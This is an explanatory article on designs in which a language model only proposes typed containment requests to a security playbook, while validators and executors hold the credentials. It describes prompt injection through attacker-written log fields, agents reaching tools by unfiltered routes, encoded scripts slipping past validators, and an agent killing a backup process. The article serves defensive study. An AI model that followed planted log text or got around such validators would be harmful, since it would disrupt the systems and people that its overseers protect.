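# Deterministic Response Playbooks That Execute Structured Requests from Language Models

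## How a model's request becomes a containment action

Automated incident response uses software to contain an attack on a computer network without waiting for a person to carry out every step. Organisations have done this for years with fixed procedures, such as cutting off a machine or blocking an address when a certain kind of alert arrives. Large language models can now read the same security data and choose among responses, which raises the question of how much power to give them. In one design, the model can only fill in a structured request, such as "isolate this host" or "revoke this token". Conventional software holds every credential, checks the request against policy, and either carries it out or rejects it.

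### The tools of a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's alerts and respond to intrusions. It relies on logs, the records that servers, laptops and firewalls keep of logins, web requests and running programs. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects these logs in one place and raises an alert when a rule match or unusual activity suggests a problem.

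Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual machines and can kill a program or cut the machine off from the network. Identity systems manage accounts and can issue or revoke the tokens that keep users logged in. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform connects to both. It runs playbooks, which are fixed, step-by-step procedures written by people, and holds the credentials for the tools the playbooks call.

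The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives system quarantine, traffic blocking and credential revocation as examples of automated responses. It also warns that a badly configured platform may misclassify ordinary behaviour as an incident, isolate the wrong system and disrupt a service. Automated containment carried this risk before language models were involved, and it still does when a model is added.

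### From alert to isolated workstation

Suppose that a workstation in an accounts department, WS-0417, starts contacting an unfamiliar outside server every sixty seconds. Analysts call this beaconing. Malware does it while waiting for orders, but so do update services and monitoring programs. The SIEM raises an alert, and a playbook passes the alert and some related log entries to the model. The model returns this record:

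```
action:    isolate_host
target:    WS-0417
evidence:  edr-event-88213
reason:    Unknown program contacts 203.0.113.40 every 60 seconds
expiry:    4 hours
```

This is a typed request, the only model output that can lead to action. Each field accepts only a declared type or a value from a list. The action must appear in the action catalogue, a closed list of the actions a request may name. The target must match a machine in the asset register, which lists the organisation's machines, their owners and how critical each one is. The evidence field points to a stored log entry, so a checker can fetch the original instead of relying on the model's paraphrase. The reason is for human readers. The expiry sets when the playbook reconnects the machine if nobody extends the isolation. Published formats vary a good deal. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) proposes a format for isolating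 a host that has a rollback plan instead of an expiry.

The request goes to the validator, ordinary code that checks it against policy and returns allow, block or escalate. The validator may return allow for a routine workstation with matching evidence. If the target were a domain controller, the server that checks logins across a Windows network, it would return block whatever reason the model gave, because a domain controller is a Tier-0 asset, a machine or service on which the whole network depends. If WS-0417 runs the monthly payroll, policy may make isolating it an approval-gated action, which requires a named person's recorded consent. The validator then returns escalate, and the playbook pages that person.

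Deciding which actions to allow and which to escalate is as much a business decision as a technical one. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the consultancy Dariel, told the trade site IT-Online that an AI system should have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse or affect more of the organisation. He considers isolating one endpoint easy to reverse and limited in reach. He suggests that leadership accept a small share of false positives among immediate actions, perhaps one or two per cent as an example, which staff would reverse by hand. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that government cyber agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions.

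After the request is allowed, the executor, which is the part of the playbook that holds credentials, calls the endpoint, identity or firewall system. It should receive permission for only this one isolation. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the host software can enforce this by tying each permission to one exact action and using it up on execution, so that nobody can use it on a different target.

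The executor then needs to record the decision and the result separately, because an approved isolation can fail, for example if the laptop is switched off. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang et al., 2026) describes a system that keeps the two apart for this reason. If that system crashes during an action, it compares its own records with the rules actually present in the firewall when it restarts. If it cannot confirm the expected rule, it leaves the case to a person instead of running the playbook again.

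A request to revoke a token can be shorter:

```
action:    revoke_token
target:    session-5d21
evidence:  idp-event-40977
reason:    Same session active in two countries within ten minutes
```

Token revocation has no expiry because a revoked token cannot be restored. An employee can easily recover from a mistaken revocation by signing in again, but the mistake could seriously disrupt an automated service that cannot enter a password.

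None of this would need a language model if the alert settled the response by itself. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, recorded a case where it did not. On their test network, a monitoring rule flagged a web server as suspicious. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, queried the logs and found two streams of traffic from the server to the same outside address. One was legitimate monitoring data on port 9200. The other came from a process with the name of a well-known logging product, and it was beaconing on port 8888. The model's report named the address together with the second port, the surrounding software admitted a single network block, and the simulated attacker got no further than the first machine. A fixed rule on the address alone would have cut off the monitoring or missed the beacon. (Somebody could of course write a rule that included the port, but only after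 knowing which port to look for.)

Choosing the action also takes judgement. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) works through an alert in which a finance analyst's account requests access to a database server it has never used before. Its software scores each possible response as 0.7 times its containment value minus 0.3 times its business impact. Isolating the workstation scores 0.599 and disabling the user scores 0.498. Isolation has both the higher estimated containment value (0.92 against 0.84) and the lower estimated business impact (0.15 against 0.30), so it would rank higher under any positive weights, and only different estimates could reverse the order.

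### What "the model holds no credentials" means

The model's prompt, its process and the account under which it runs contain no credentials for the EDR console, the identity system or the firewall. The model also has no network path to those tools. This second restriction matters because logs routinely contain credentials and connection strings, as Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. A model may well read a working password, but it cannot use it without a route to the system that accepts it.

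The remaining condition is that no free text from the model reaches a command. In the system Koutidis and colleagues describe, the model picks from a short list of intents: block an IP address, kill a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script for which the managing software supplies the template. For each intent, the managing software selects a command template for the target's operating system. It checks the model's argument against a strict pattern, such as the exact form of an IP address, and only then inserts it into the template. After a scan for forbidden programs and for characters with a special meaning to a command shell, a small program on the endpoint runs the command. An attacker who controls the model's output can therefore influence the choice of intent and argument but, in their words, "never command syntax".

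The reason field is exempt from this treatment because it exists to hold prose. It belongs in the case record and on the analyst's screen. A playbook that pasted it into a script or a database query would reintroduce the injection vulnerability.

Permission to read is separate from permission to act, and the model's side needs some form of read access. Barbieri and colleagues let their model query one read-only log index, and they cap the number of queries and the records each query returns. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design in which several models vote on proposed changes to cloud infrastructure, is stricter. Trusted software fetches the relevant system state in advance and places it as read-only files in a sandbox with no connection to the target systems. Koutidis and colleagues give the model a summary of the incident and a redacted log excerpt.

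Strict versions can hide evidence the model needs. In the PocketAgents trace, the model found the beacon by grouping traffic by process, address and port. A prepared excerpt that listed only addresses would have hidden what distinguished the beacon. Looser versions expose the model to more secrets and more of the attacker's text. Read access can do harm even without the power to act, because a model can repeat a secret from the logs in its reply. An organisation that uses a hosted model also sends its log data to an outside company.

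### Filtered tool use and advice only

Two other arrangements look similar and put authority in different places.

| Arrangement | What the model produces | What selects the action | Where the response credentials sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | A typed request | The model, from the action catalogue | With the executor |
| Filtered tool use | A call to a response tool | The model | With the agent, behind a filter |
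| Advice only | Text for analysts | Human-written rules | With separate response software |

Under filtered tool use, an agent (a model in a loop with tools) calls the response systems itself, and a policy layer inspects each call. Addington's threat model starts from this arrangement and describes the agent as a highly privileged user with access to the EDR and firewall interfaces. It places a deny-by-default layer called Agent-Lock in front of those interfaces. The agent's output is a typed record much like the one for WS-0417, and the layer returns the same three verdicts, so the arrangements would look almost the same on a diagram.

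The two designs differ when the filter fails. An agent with its own credentials that finds an unfiltered route to the tools, such as a forgotten script or a second interface, has the full authority of its account. A model that can only propose actions cannot use such a route, because the tools require a credential it does not have. For this reason, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* rejects direct credentials for agents as a breach of least privilege, the principle that each component should hold only the permissions its task requires. Slankamenac makes the same point about prompts. He says an agent told not to disable privileged accounts without approval will probably comply, but if the rule really matters, the agent should not have that permission without an approval step. In practice the designs are close, since moving the credentials from Addington's agent to Agent-Lock would produce the proposing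 design.

A system can also limit the model to giving advice. Huynh and colleagues designed such a system for school and university networks, in which rules set an alert's severity and select the playbook before the model receives any input. The model then writes an analysis. For a high-risk alert, containment may already have happened by then. For a medium-risk alert, the analysis is for the administrator who must approve the response. The model cannot change the severity, the playbook, the time limit or the firewall.

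This protects better against a bad choice of action, but it gives up most of what the model could contribute. Huynh and colleagues ran ten synthetic cases three times each and scored the written analysis automatically. Rules with prepared reference texts met every criterion in all 30 runs, while the version with a model did so in 18. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and the cases all belonged to categories for which prepared texts existed. The result therefore provides little evidence about stronger models or unfamiliar attacks, but it suggests that a model has little to add when the rules already cover an alert.

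### Why keep the model away from the tools

Attackers write part of what the model reads. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists log fields that an outsider can fill with any text: the browser's user-agent string, the requested web address, the request body, the name in a DNS lookup, and the username in a failed login. Anyone who probes a public website can put a sentence in one of these fields, such as a fake note from a SOC administrator saying that the entry is harmless, and the defender's own logging delivers it to the model. The attacker needs no account and no separate request, since the same request carries both the attack and the message.

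Planting such text in data that a model reads, so that the model treats it as an instruction, is called prompt injection. How often it works depends heavily on the wording and the task, and it is doubtful that anyone can rule it out altogether. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which data typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep a command separate from its data. A language model receives both as a single sequence of text to continue. He therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and recommends ordinary, non-model safeguards on what the system can do. The command templates of Koutidis and colleagues fit that advice because they separate commands from data in the model's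 output, although the model's input still mixes them.

He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, this means a model that reads log lines from a stranger on the internet should have no privileges in the SOC, because the stranger has none. The proposing design nearly achieves this, but the executor still acts with full privileges on a request that the stranger may have shaped. A careful validator therefore needs provenance, a record of the source and field each piece of evidence came from, to tell who could have written it.

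Models also make mistakes without tampering. Koutidis and colleagues ran three simulated attacks against a test installation that used a locally run 14-billion-parameter model, which proposed 41 actions in response to 54 alerts. For password guessing, all 36 proposals named the right action and address. When an intruder had opened a remote command session, the model rightly proposed killing a process but took the target from the alert's metadata instead of using the process number in the log. When the intruder was using a stolen account, the model four times proposed blocking an IP address and never proposed disabling the user. The paper does not trace either error to planted text.

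The test ran in manual mode, so no command went out. Otherwise, the argument check would have rejected one of the two errors, because its target did not have the form of a process number. The other would have gone through, because blocking a well-formed address is a permitted action. Koutidis and colleagues count the latter error as contained because the model stayed within the list. That seems generous, since an intruder with a working password can log in again from another address. It is a mild example of a valid but harmful request, which passes every check but is still the wrong thing to do.

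Checks on requests also cannot catch a model's failure to make one. If planted text causes the model to classify the beaconing from WS-0417 as routine, the validator has no request to inspect. The playbook needs its own rule for that case, such as sending an analyst every alert above a certain severity that does not lead to a request.

The value of the design depends on which requests the model can no longer express and which facts the playbook can check. An analyst might want WS-0417 isolated until midnight, except for its connection to the backup server, but the model can't request that if the catalogue's only entry is `isolate_host`. Code can confirm that WS-0417 exists, that it is not a Tier-0 asset and that event 88213 is in the log. It is much harder to determine by rule whether the program behind that event is malware or a badly documented update service.

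## What published request formats can and cannot express

The designer of a request format decides in advance what a model can ask for during an incident. OASIS, a technical standards consortium, publishes two public formats that let security products exchange commands and procedures. Neither depends on a language model. Other formats belong to research systems in which a model chooses the response.

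### OpenC2, a language of single commands

OpenC2 (Open Command and Control) is a language for sending one command at a time from a managing application to a security tool. In the 2024 draft of version 2.0, a command must have exactly one action and one target. It may also carry arguments, such as a duration, and a profile, which identifies the kind of function that should carry it out. OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019) had an actuator field in place of the profile, and OASIS defined the actuator as whatever executes the action on the target. In the newer draft, a command to isolate WS-0417 for four hours would look like this:

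```
{
  "action":  "contain",
  "target":  { "device": { "hostname": "WS-0417" } },
  "args":    { "duration": 14400000,
               "comment": "Beaconing to 203.0.113.40" },
  "profile": "er"
}
```

The duration is in milliseconds, and `er` stands for endpoint response.

The action list has 20 verbs, including `deny`, `contain`, `stop`, `delete`, `restore` and `investigate`, and OASIS forbids extending it. The 17 basic target types include devices, files, processes, domain names and ranges of network addresses. A profile may add more target types, and would have to do so to support token revocation, because the basic list has no type for a user account or a login session.

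OpenC2 has a fixed list of verbs, but some of them are broad. The verb `remediate`, for example, requires the recipient to eliminate a vulnerability or attack point but leaves the method open. The defaults are also broad, since a command without time arguments stays in force indefinitely, and a command without a profile runs under every profile on the receiving tool that supports that action and target. A validator that accepts OpenC2 from a model should probably require both a duration and a profile, although OASIS makes them optional.

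OpenC2's bigger gap is that it has no standard field for evidence, such as the log entry that would support an action. The only standard place for a reason is a `comment` for human readers. OASIS designed the language on the assumption that somebody has already detected the event, decided to act and established that the action is warranted. When a language model proposes the action, its decision is still in doubt, so OpenC2 fits more naturally after the validator, between the executor and the tool.

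### CACAO, a language of whole procedures

OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, published in November 2023, covers complete playbooks. A CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) playbook is a set of named steps, each with a pointer to the next. An action step holds commands. An if step chooses between two branches, a switch step chooses among several, and a while step repeats a branch as long as a condition holds. A parallel step starts several branches and waits for all to finish. Steps can have delays, timeouts and different next steps for success and failure.

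The fragment below isolates a machine unless its backup is running. It uses shortened identifiers and omits some required fields.

```
"check-backup": {
  "type":      "if-condition",
  "condition": "__backup_running__:value == 'true'",
  "on_true":   "page-analyst",
  "on_false":  "isolate-host"
},
"isolate-host": {
  "type":       "action",
  "commands":   [ { "type": "openc2-http", ... } ],
  "timeout":    60000,
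  "on_success": "revoke-tokens",
  "on_failure": "page-analyst"
}
```

An earlier step would have to query the backup system for its state and store the result in the variable. The isolation step contains an OpenC2 command, so the two standards work together. SOARCA, an open-source program, already runs such files. COSSAS's *Executable playbooks* explains how SOARCA follows the branches, and COSSAS lists SSH, HTTP and OpenC2 as ways for it to reach other systems.

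OASIS leaves each implementation to decide what counts as success for the `on_success` pointer, and in SOARCA that depends on the component that runs the step. An EDR console might report success when it accepts an isolation order, while the laptop is still online. OpenC2 uses code 102 for a command that the tool has accepted but not completed, and 200 for one that has succeeded. A playbook that moves on at 102 may revoke tokens too early, before the laptop is offline.

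If people write the CACAO playbook, the model only needs to start it with a typed request. The playbook can then branch on the backup state even though the request contains no condition. If the model writes the playbook, the validator has to check a small program instead of a single record.

### The catalogues of three research systems

The research systems have shorter lists than OpenC2, and the lists overlap less than one might expect.

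| Response | Koutidis and colleagues | Roy and Singh | Addington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a machine | – | Perhaps `QUARANTINE_ACCESS` | `ISOLATE_HOST` |
| Block an address | Block IP | – | `BLOCK_IP` |
| Stop a program | Kill process | – | `KILL_PROCESS` |
| Remove a file | Quarantine file, delete file | – | – |
| Restrict an account | Disable user | `RESTRICT_PRIVILEGES` | `REVOKE_USER` |
| End a login session | – | `REVOKE_SESSION` | – |
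| Require a second login factor | – | `ENABLE_MFA` | – |
| Change access rules | – | – | `MODIFY_ACL` |
| Only watch | – | `MONITOR_ONLY` | – |
| Run a prepared script | Custom script | – | – |

A model using the catalogue of Koutidis and colleagues could not ask to isolate WS-0417. It could ask to block 203.0.113.40 or kill the beaconing program, but an intruder with a second outside address or another way into the machine would remain connected. Roy and Singh concentrate on identity, so their list would suit a stolen account better. With it, a model could ask to end the intruder's session or require a second login factor without locking the employee out for long.

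It isn't clear, however, that Roy and Singh's list of five primitives is complete. They introduce it with the word "include", and the two highest-ranked responses in their demonstration, isolating a workstation and disabling a user, do not appear in it under those names. A reader can guess that `QUARANTINE_ACCESS` covers isolating the workstation, but a validator needs an exact entry that defines what the executor will do.

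The length of a list is also a poor measure of what its entries can do. In Addington's catalogue, `MODIFY_ACL` changes an access control list, the record of who or what may use a resource. Depending on its parameters, that one entry might remove an intruder's access or grant it.

### What a single request leaves out

Suppose an intruder adds a rule to a finance manager's mailbox that forwards every invoice to an outside address. The right response is to delete the rule. A model whose catalogue offers only `disable_user` can lock the manager out, but the mail server may keep forwarding the invoices. Adding `delete_mail_rule` to the catalogue solves this case, but the validator must then look up the rule, confirm that it belongs to the named mailbox and make sure the executor saves a copy in case the rule was legitimate. Most new actions need a check of this kind. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge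 that their list favours containment. Patching a machine or restoring an earlier configuration would need a wider list of permitted programs or human approval.

Conditions are harder to restore than missing actions. Suppose a file server shows signs of compromise during its nightly backup. An analyst might ask to isolate it unless the backup is running, but `isolate_host` cannot express that condition. Addington describes a similar accident, in which an agent notices high processor load on a server, overlooks a maintenance window and kills the backup process.

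His request format has a structured list of preconditions, each with a name, a source, a confidence value and a pointer to a stored log entry, which code can at least fetch. The precondition in his example is malicious traffic already observed in the EDR records, whereas a backup can start between the check and the isolation. The executor would therefore have to check again immediately before acting, and policy would have to specify what happens if the backup system doesn't respond. A standing rule against isolating any server during its backup would make the extra request field unnecessary, but only if somebody had anticipated that condition.

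Order matters when an intruder has both an employee's password and an open session. If the playbook revokes the session before it disables the account, the intruder can sign in again in between. Two separate typed requests don't specify an order, and the validator may even impose the wrong one by allowing the revocation at once and holding the request to disable the account for approval. A CACAO plan can specify the order, but the validator then has to examine every path through the plan, including the one where the first step succeeds and the second fails.

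It also has to examine the steps in combination. Addington gives the example of an attacker who tries to have a monitoring program killed before a malicious change to an access control list. One of his rules escalates after more than three medium-risk actions in less than 60 seconds, so it would miss that pair. Another, against disconnecting core monitoring systems, might catch it.

Some incidents need a partial measure, such as the block on a single port in the PocketAgents case. The block-IP intent of Koutidis and colleagues takes an address, so it would have stopped the legitimate monitoring too. OpenC2 can express the narrower block because the target of `deny` can be a connection, defined by source and destination addresses, ports and a protocol.

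More parameters also mean more ways to fill them in wrongly. An OpenC2 connection needs only one of its fields, so a target that contains only the protocol `tcp` is valid in form. A firewall that treats missing fields as wildcards would then block almost everything. The address fields also accept ranges, such as `203.0.113.0/24`, which covers 256 addresses, or `0.0.0.0/0`, which covers every IPv4 address. The validator therefore needs to limit how much one request can affect, as well as check the type of each field.

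A response may need to change after its first result. For example, the playbook might kill the beaconing program on WS-0417, and a minute later a scheduled task might restart it under another name. A while step in CACAO could keep killing the program, but removing the scheduled task requires a branch written in advance. Without one, the playbook can return the result to the model and accept another request. This allows the response to change, but the number of rounds needs a cap. The result also becomes new input to the model. An OpenC2 reply has a numeric status code and may include free text, which could contain a process name the attacker chose. Returning only the code is safer, but then the model doesn't receive the reason the action failed.

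The reason for a request can matter as much as the action. A language model might request isolation of the payroll server because a program is encrypting its files, or because a scan found an old malicious attachment that nobody opened. Many organisations would interrupt payroll in the first case but not the second. The action and target are the same in both, so a validator that ignores the reason has to treat the requests alike.

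A designer could replace the prose reason with a value from a list, such as `active_encryption`, and let policy depend on it. An attacker who controlled the model's output would then choose the most urgent value every time. Addington's format has the same weakness if policy trusts its risk level and confidence value, because the model supplies both. The validator would have to confirm the reason independently, for example by requiring an EDR record of mass file changes on that server, and check that record's provenance.

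### The custom-script entry

All of these repairs take design work, and a catalogue entry that accepts scripts appears to make them unnecessary. A model that can submit a script can express new actions, conditions, order, partial measures and reactions to results. The catalogue then no longer limits what the model can request, even though its list of entries is fixed.

The safety of the custom-script template of Koutidis and colleagues depends largely on who writes the script. If the template is fixed and the model fills in one checked argument, such as a filename, each script is just another action in the catalogue. If the template accepts script text as its argument, the model could run anything that the later scans fail to catch. The paper does not list the scripts, and the name of the intent fits both cases, so a SOC that adopts such a catalogue should review the templates themselves.

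CACAO allows free-form commands. Its command types include Bash, PowerShell and SSH, and complex scripts are encoded in base64, which makes them unreadable at a glance. One of OASIS's own examples is a PowerShell script that disables Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software. The example is meant to illustrate the encoding, but it would be a hard case for a validator because the record has the correct form and names a standard command type. The harm is apparent only to someone who decodes the script and works out what it does. A search for forbidden words may stop this script, but an attacker can write another that avoids those words.

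OpenC2 has a fixed list of twenty actions, but it could still carry arbitrary commands to some endpoint tools, because one of the actions is `start` and a process target can include the full command line. A SOC can use OpenC2's standard query for the pairs of actions and targets a tool supports to check for this pair, and leave it out of the catalogue.

A designer who wants conditional, ordered steps without open-ended scripts can keep CACAO's branching and restrict the commands. The validator could accept only CACAO plans whose action steps contain OpenC2 commands from an approved list of action-target pairs. Alternatively, the model could name a playbook that people have already reviewed, since CACAO has a step type for running one playbook from inside another. The request should then specify the playbook's version. Otherwise, CACAO treats the latest available version as valid, and anyone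 able to edit the playbook could change what an approved request does.

### A small choice can do great harm

The effect of a closed catalogue can be put in numbers. Take an organisation where the playbook can isolate any of 5,000 hosts and disable any of 8,000 accounts, and ignore the expiry and the reason. There are 5,000 + 8,000 = 13,000 possible requests. The information in a choice among *N* options, if all are equally likely, is log₂ *N* bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single one out:

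log₂ 13,000 ≈ 13.7 bits

An attacker who fully controls the model's output can therefore make each request carry about 13.7 bits of information. A 200-character free-text command using the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard could carry about 1,300 bits.

This helps the defender, mainly because people can inspect a list of 13,000 requests before any of them runs. Addington's checks added an average of 54 milliseconds to each action. At that speed, a SOC could run every possible request through the validator in about twelve minutes and review what it would allow, which would be impossible with every possible 200-character command.

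The number of bits is a poor guide to harm, though. Suppose four of the 5,000 hosts are domain controllers. A model that chose requests at random would name one about once in 3,250 attempts, but an attacker can name one on the first attempt, and isolating it could stop people across the company from logging in. Removing the four from the list leaves 12,996 requests, which reduces the attacker's choice by less than a thousandth of a bit but eliminates the most damaging requests on the list.

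Adding a `block_ip` action that accepts any IPv4 address raises the number of possible requests to about 4.3 billion, or 32 bits. Nearly all the new requests are harmless because they block addresses that nobody in the organisation contacts.

A few of those addresses belong to the domain controllers. Addington's sample rule for Tier-0 assets covers only isolation and shutdown, so it does not apply to a request to block a controller's address on an internal firewall, which could cause much the same outage. He gives a related example with DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. An agent that finds an attacker sending stolen data out through DNS can stop it by blocking the DNS server, but this also makes the network unusable. His broader rule blocks any sequence of actions that would cut core identity or monitoring systems off from the SOC, regardless of what the actions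 are called. To apply it, the validator needs an accurate map of which systems depend on which connections.

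## Formal limits on what a checker can enforce

Even a validator with perfect records could not enforce some policies. It receives requests one at a time and can refuse them, but it cannot ensure that anyone isolates an infected machine. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which policies this kind of checker can guarantee.

### What refusal can guarantee

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and most operating-system access controls belong to this class. The decision to halt can depend on what the program has done so far but not on what it will do later. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which have the form "this never happens".

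Formally, an execution σ is a sequence of steps, and a policy *P* is the set of acceptable executions. *P* is a safety property if every unacceptable execution goes wrong at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it:

if σ is not in *P*, then for some *i*, no continuation of σ's first *i* steps is in *P*

"Never isolate a Tier-0 asset" fits this definition. Any execution that violates it contains a first forbidden isolation, which no later step can erase. The monitor can refuse that isolation when the execution reaches it.

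A liveness property has the form "this eventually happens", and every finite sequence of steps has some continuation that satisfies it. "Isolate every compromised host" is a liveness property because it sets no deadline. Even if WS-0417 has been beaconing for three weeks, the playbook could still isolate it tomorrow, but the validator cannot make that happen by refusing requests. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except providing the service, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing.

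Adding a deadline doesn't help a monitor that can only refuse. "Isolate the host within ten minutes of signal X" is a safety property, because the violation is final once ten minutes have passed. But Schneider points out that halting a program can't enforce a limit on elapsed time, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Refusal can therefore enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

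*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this result to language-model agents. A deterministic gate that decides before each action can enforce exactly those safety policies whose conditions it can evaluate and keep track of. For example, the gate can look up whether a request targets a Tier-0 asset. "Never isolate a healthy machine" is also a safety policy, but no register lists which machines are healthy, so the gate has to rely on a fallible judge.

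For a judge of that kind, Ray derives a trade-off from classical statistics. For any tolerated rate of missed violations, there is a lowest rate of wrongly blocked actions that any rule using the same information can achieve. This version of the result assumes that blocking doesn't change what the agent proposes next. Once its rule reaches that limit, a SOC that wants to catch more valid but harmful requests without blocking more good ones needs better evidence, because another rule over the same fields can't improve the trade-off.

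### Adding the missing step

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) gave the monitor more powers. Their monitors edit the stream of actions before it takes effect. They are automata, abstract machines that change state as actions arrive. A suppression automaton can drop one action and continue, much as a validator blocks one request and waits for the next. An insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both.

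They require any such monitor to produce output that obeys the policy and to preserve the meaning of any input that already obeyed it. Without the second requirement, a validator that refused everything would count as a perfect enforcer of the Tier-0 rule.

By this standard, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite sequences, including many that are not safety properties. It holds back every action until the sequence so far is acceptable. For example, if customers in a market must pay for the apples they take, the automaton holds back the "take" action until the payment arrives, then releases both. A playbook does much the same with an approval-gated action, holding the request until someone consents. This delays containment, so an intruder can keep using a stolen account while the request waits.

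Holding back actions also fails when the model's next action depends on the result of the previous one. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if every acceptable action must go through before the next arrives, and the program may attempt actions in any order, edit automata enforce only safety properties and so have no advantage over monitors that can only halt. Ray finds the same weakness in gates for agents and gives the example of an irreversible payment that needs a later confirmation. The gate can't recall the payment once sent, and blocking it would also block customers who were about to confirm.

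Insertion is more useful for a SOC. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate it with a San Francisco cable car, where a passenger may show a ticket before or after boarding and does no harm by showing it twice. When someone boards without having shown a ticket, the automaton inserts the showing. Isolation is similarly convenient because isolating a machine that is already isolated changes little. A playbook can therefore enforce the ten-minute rule with a timer:

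```
signal X arrives for host H:       start a nine-minute timer for H
EDR confirms that H is isolated:   cancel the timer
timer runs out:                    isolate H
```

None of these steps involves the model. It can still request the isolation earlier, but the timer keeps running even if planted text causes the model to classify the alert as harmless.

The automata of Ligatti and colleagues act only when an action arrives, so they cannot enforce a deadline on their own. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which concerns the European data protection law, adds a clock to the enforcer. It also classifies each event by whether the enforcer can observe it, suppress it or cause it. To isolate a laptop within a set time of event X, the enforcer must be able to observe X and cause the isolation. It cannot isolate a laptop that is switched off, so a playbook can guarantee only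 that it will send the isolation order in time.

Observing X is the harder requirement, because ordinary code has to recognise it. The verifier in *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) inserts missing steps and removes unapproved ones. For X, it uses a text pattern typical of a reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider a command line on the machine. "The model considers this host compromised" can't serve as X, because a deceived model never sends the signal. Insertion is therefore most dependable for attacks that code can already recognise, and those attacks least need a language model.

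Inserting actions can also bring rules into conflict. Schneider shows that several halting monitors can run side by side and enforce all their policies. But if signal X arrives for a domain controller, the ten-minute rule requires isolating it and the Tier-0 rule forbids doing so, so no enforcer can satisfy both. Someone must decide in advance which rule takes precedence. The playbook should also send the actions it inserts through the validator.

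### The Clark-Wilson model

The closest classical description of the proposing design is in David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), which explains how companies protect their accounts from fraud and error. Their model divides data into constrained items, whose validity the system guarantees, and unconstrained items, such as text a clerk types. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained items, and each must leave them in a valid state.

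One of their rules covers untrusted input. A procedure that accepts an unconstrained item must, for any possible value of that item, either convert it into a valid constrained item or reject it. Here, the typed request is the unconstrained item and the validator is the procedure. Covering every possible value is a high standard, which reviewers could plausibly meet for the 13,000 requests in the earlier example, but hardly for a catalogue entry that accepts scripts.

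Other parts of the model also have counterparts in the playbook. Under the model, the system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data, much as the playbook's policy limits what the executor may do. Procedures must log enough to reconstruct each operation. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it. In a SOC, this would mean that whoever writes the validator's policy should not approve the requests that the validator escalates.

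However, certification is a human judgement, and the model includes no method for getting it right. Clark and Wilson also recognise that valid records may not match the outside world. A ledger can balance while listing stock that isn't in the warehouse, and the computer can't verify what is there. Their remedy is separation of duty, in which different people order, receive and pay for the goods.

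A valid but harmful request has the same defect as that ledger. The request to isolate WS-0417 may be correct in every field even though the suspicious program is an update service. Human approval can provide separation of duty only if the approver looks at the original evidence. An approver who reads only the model's `reason` field is checking the model's request against the model's own explanation.

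### Agent-Lock's proof for Tier-0 assets

Addington gives a formal guarantee for Agent-Lock, the policy layer he places between an agent and the response tools. The rule behind it is short:

BLOCK if the action is in *D* and the target is a Tier-0 asset in the register

*D* is the set of disruptive actions, for which he gives the examples `ISOLATE_HOST`, `SHUTDOWN`, `REVOKE_USER` and `MODIFY_ACL`. His theorem is that no executed action can disrupt a Tier-0 asset in any decision step where an attacker has manipulated at most one log record. It rests on three assumptions:

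- **A1:** The register labels Tier-0 assets correctly, and Agent-Lock treats an unknown asset as Tier-0.
- **A2:** The response tools do what the allowed action specifies, with no side effects beyond those the system models.
- **A3:** The attacker can manipulate at most one log record per decision step and cannot directly change the register or Agent-Lock's code.

Agent-Lock executes an action only when the verdict is "allow", and the rule returns "block" for every disruptive action aimed at a Tier-0 asset. A manipulated log record may change what the model proposes, but it cannot change the register or the rule, so no disruptive action aimed at a Tier-0 asset reaches the tools.

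This works because the verdict depends only on the type of action and the register's entry for the target, not on the model's reason, its confidence or the log. The checker would still block the action if an attacker rewrote every log or dictated the model's output word for word, so the proof doesn't need the limit of one manipulated record. From A3, it uses only the assumption that the attacker can't alter the register or the code.

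The guarantee covers one decision step. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that runtime monitors generally guarantee only one step or a few. One step is mostly enough for this rule, because Agent-Lock applies it to every request. It is not enough when an allowed action changes the register or gives an intruder access to it, so the server that holds the register should itself be a Tier-0 asset.

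The theorem is that no action *disrupts* a Tier-0 asset, but the proof shows only that no listed action *aimed at* one gets through. Several ordinary situations either fall outside what the proof covers or break an assumption.

If an administrator turns an ordinary server into a domain controller and the register still lists it as Tier-1, the rule would allow its isolation. Treating unknown machines as Tier-0 doesn't help, because this machine is in the register under the wrong tier. Agent-Lock copies the register once an hour and caches the labels for 60 minutes, so it could use an outdated label for almost two hours after the correction if the copying doesn't clear the cache. The Tier-0 default also has a drawback. An intruder's laptop plugged into an office socket probably isn't in the register, so it would count as Tier-0 and the rule would block its isolation.

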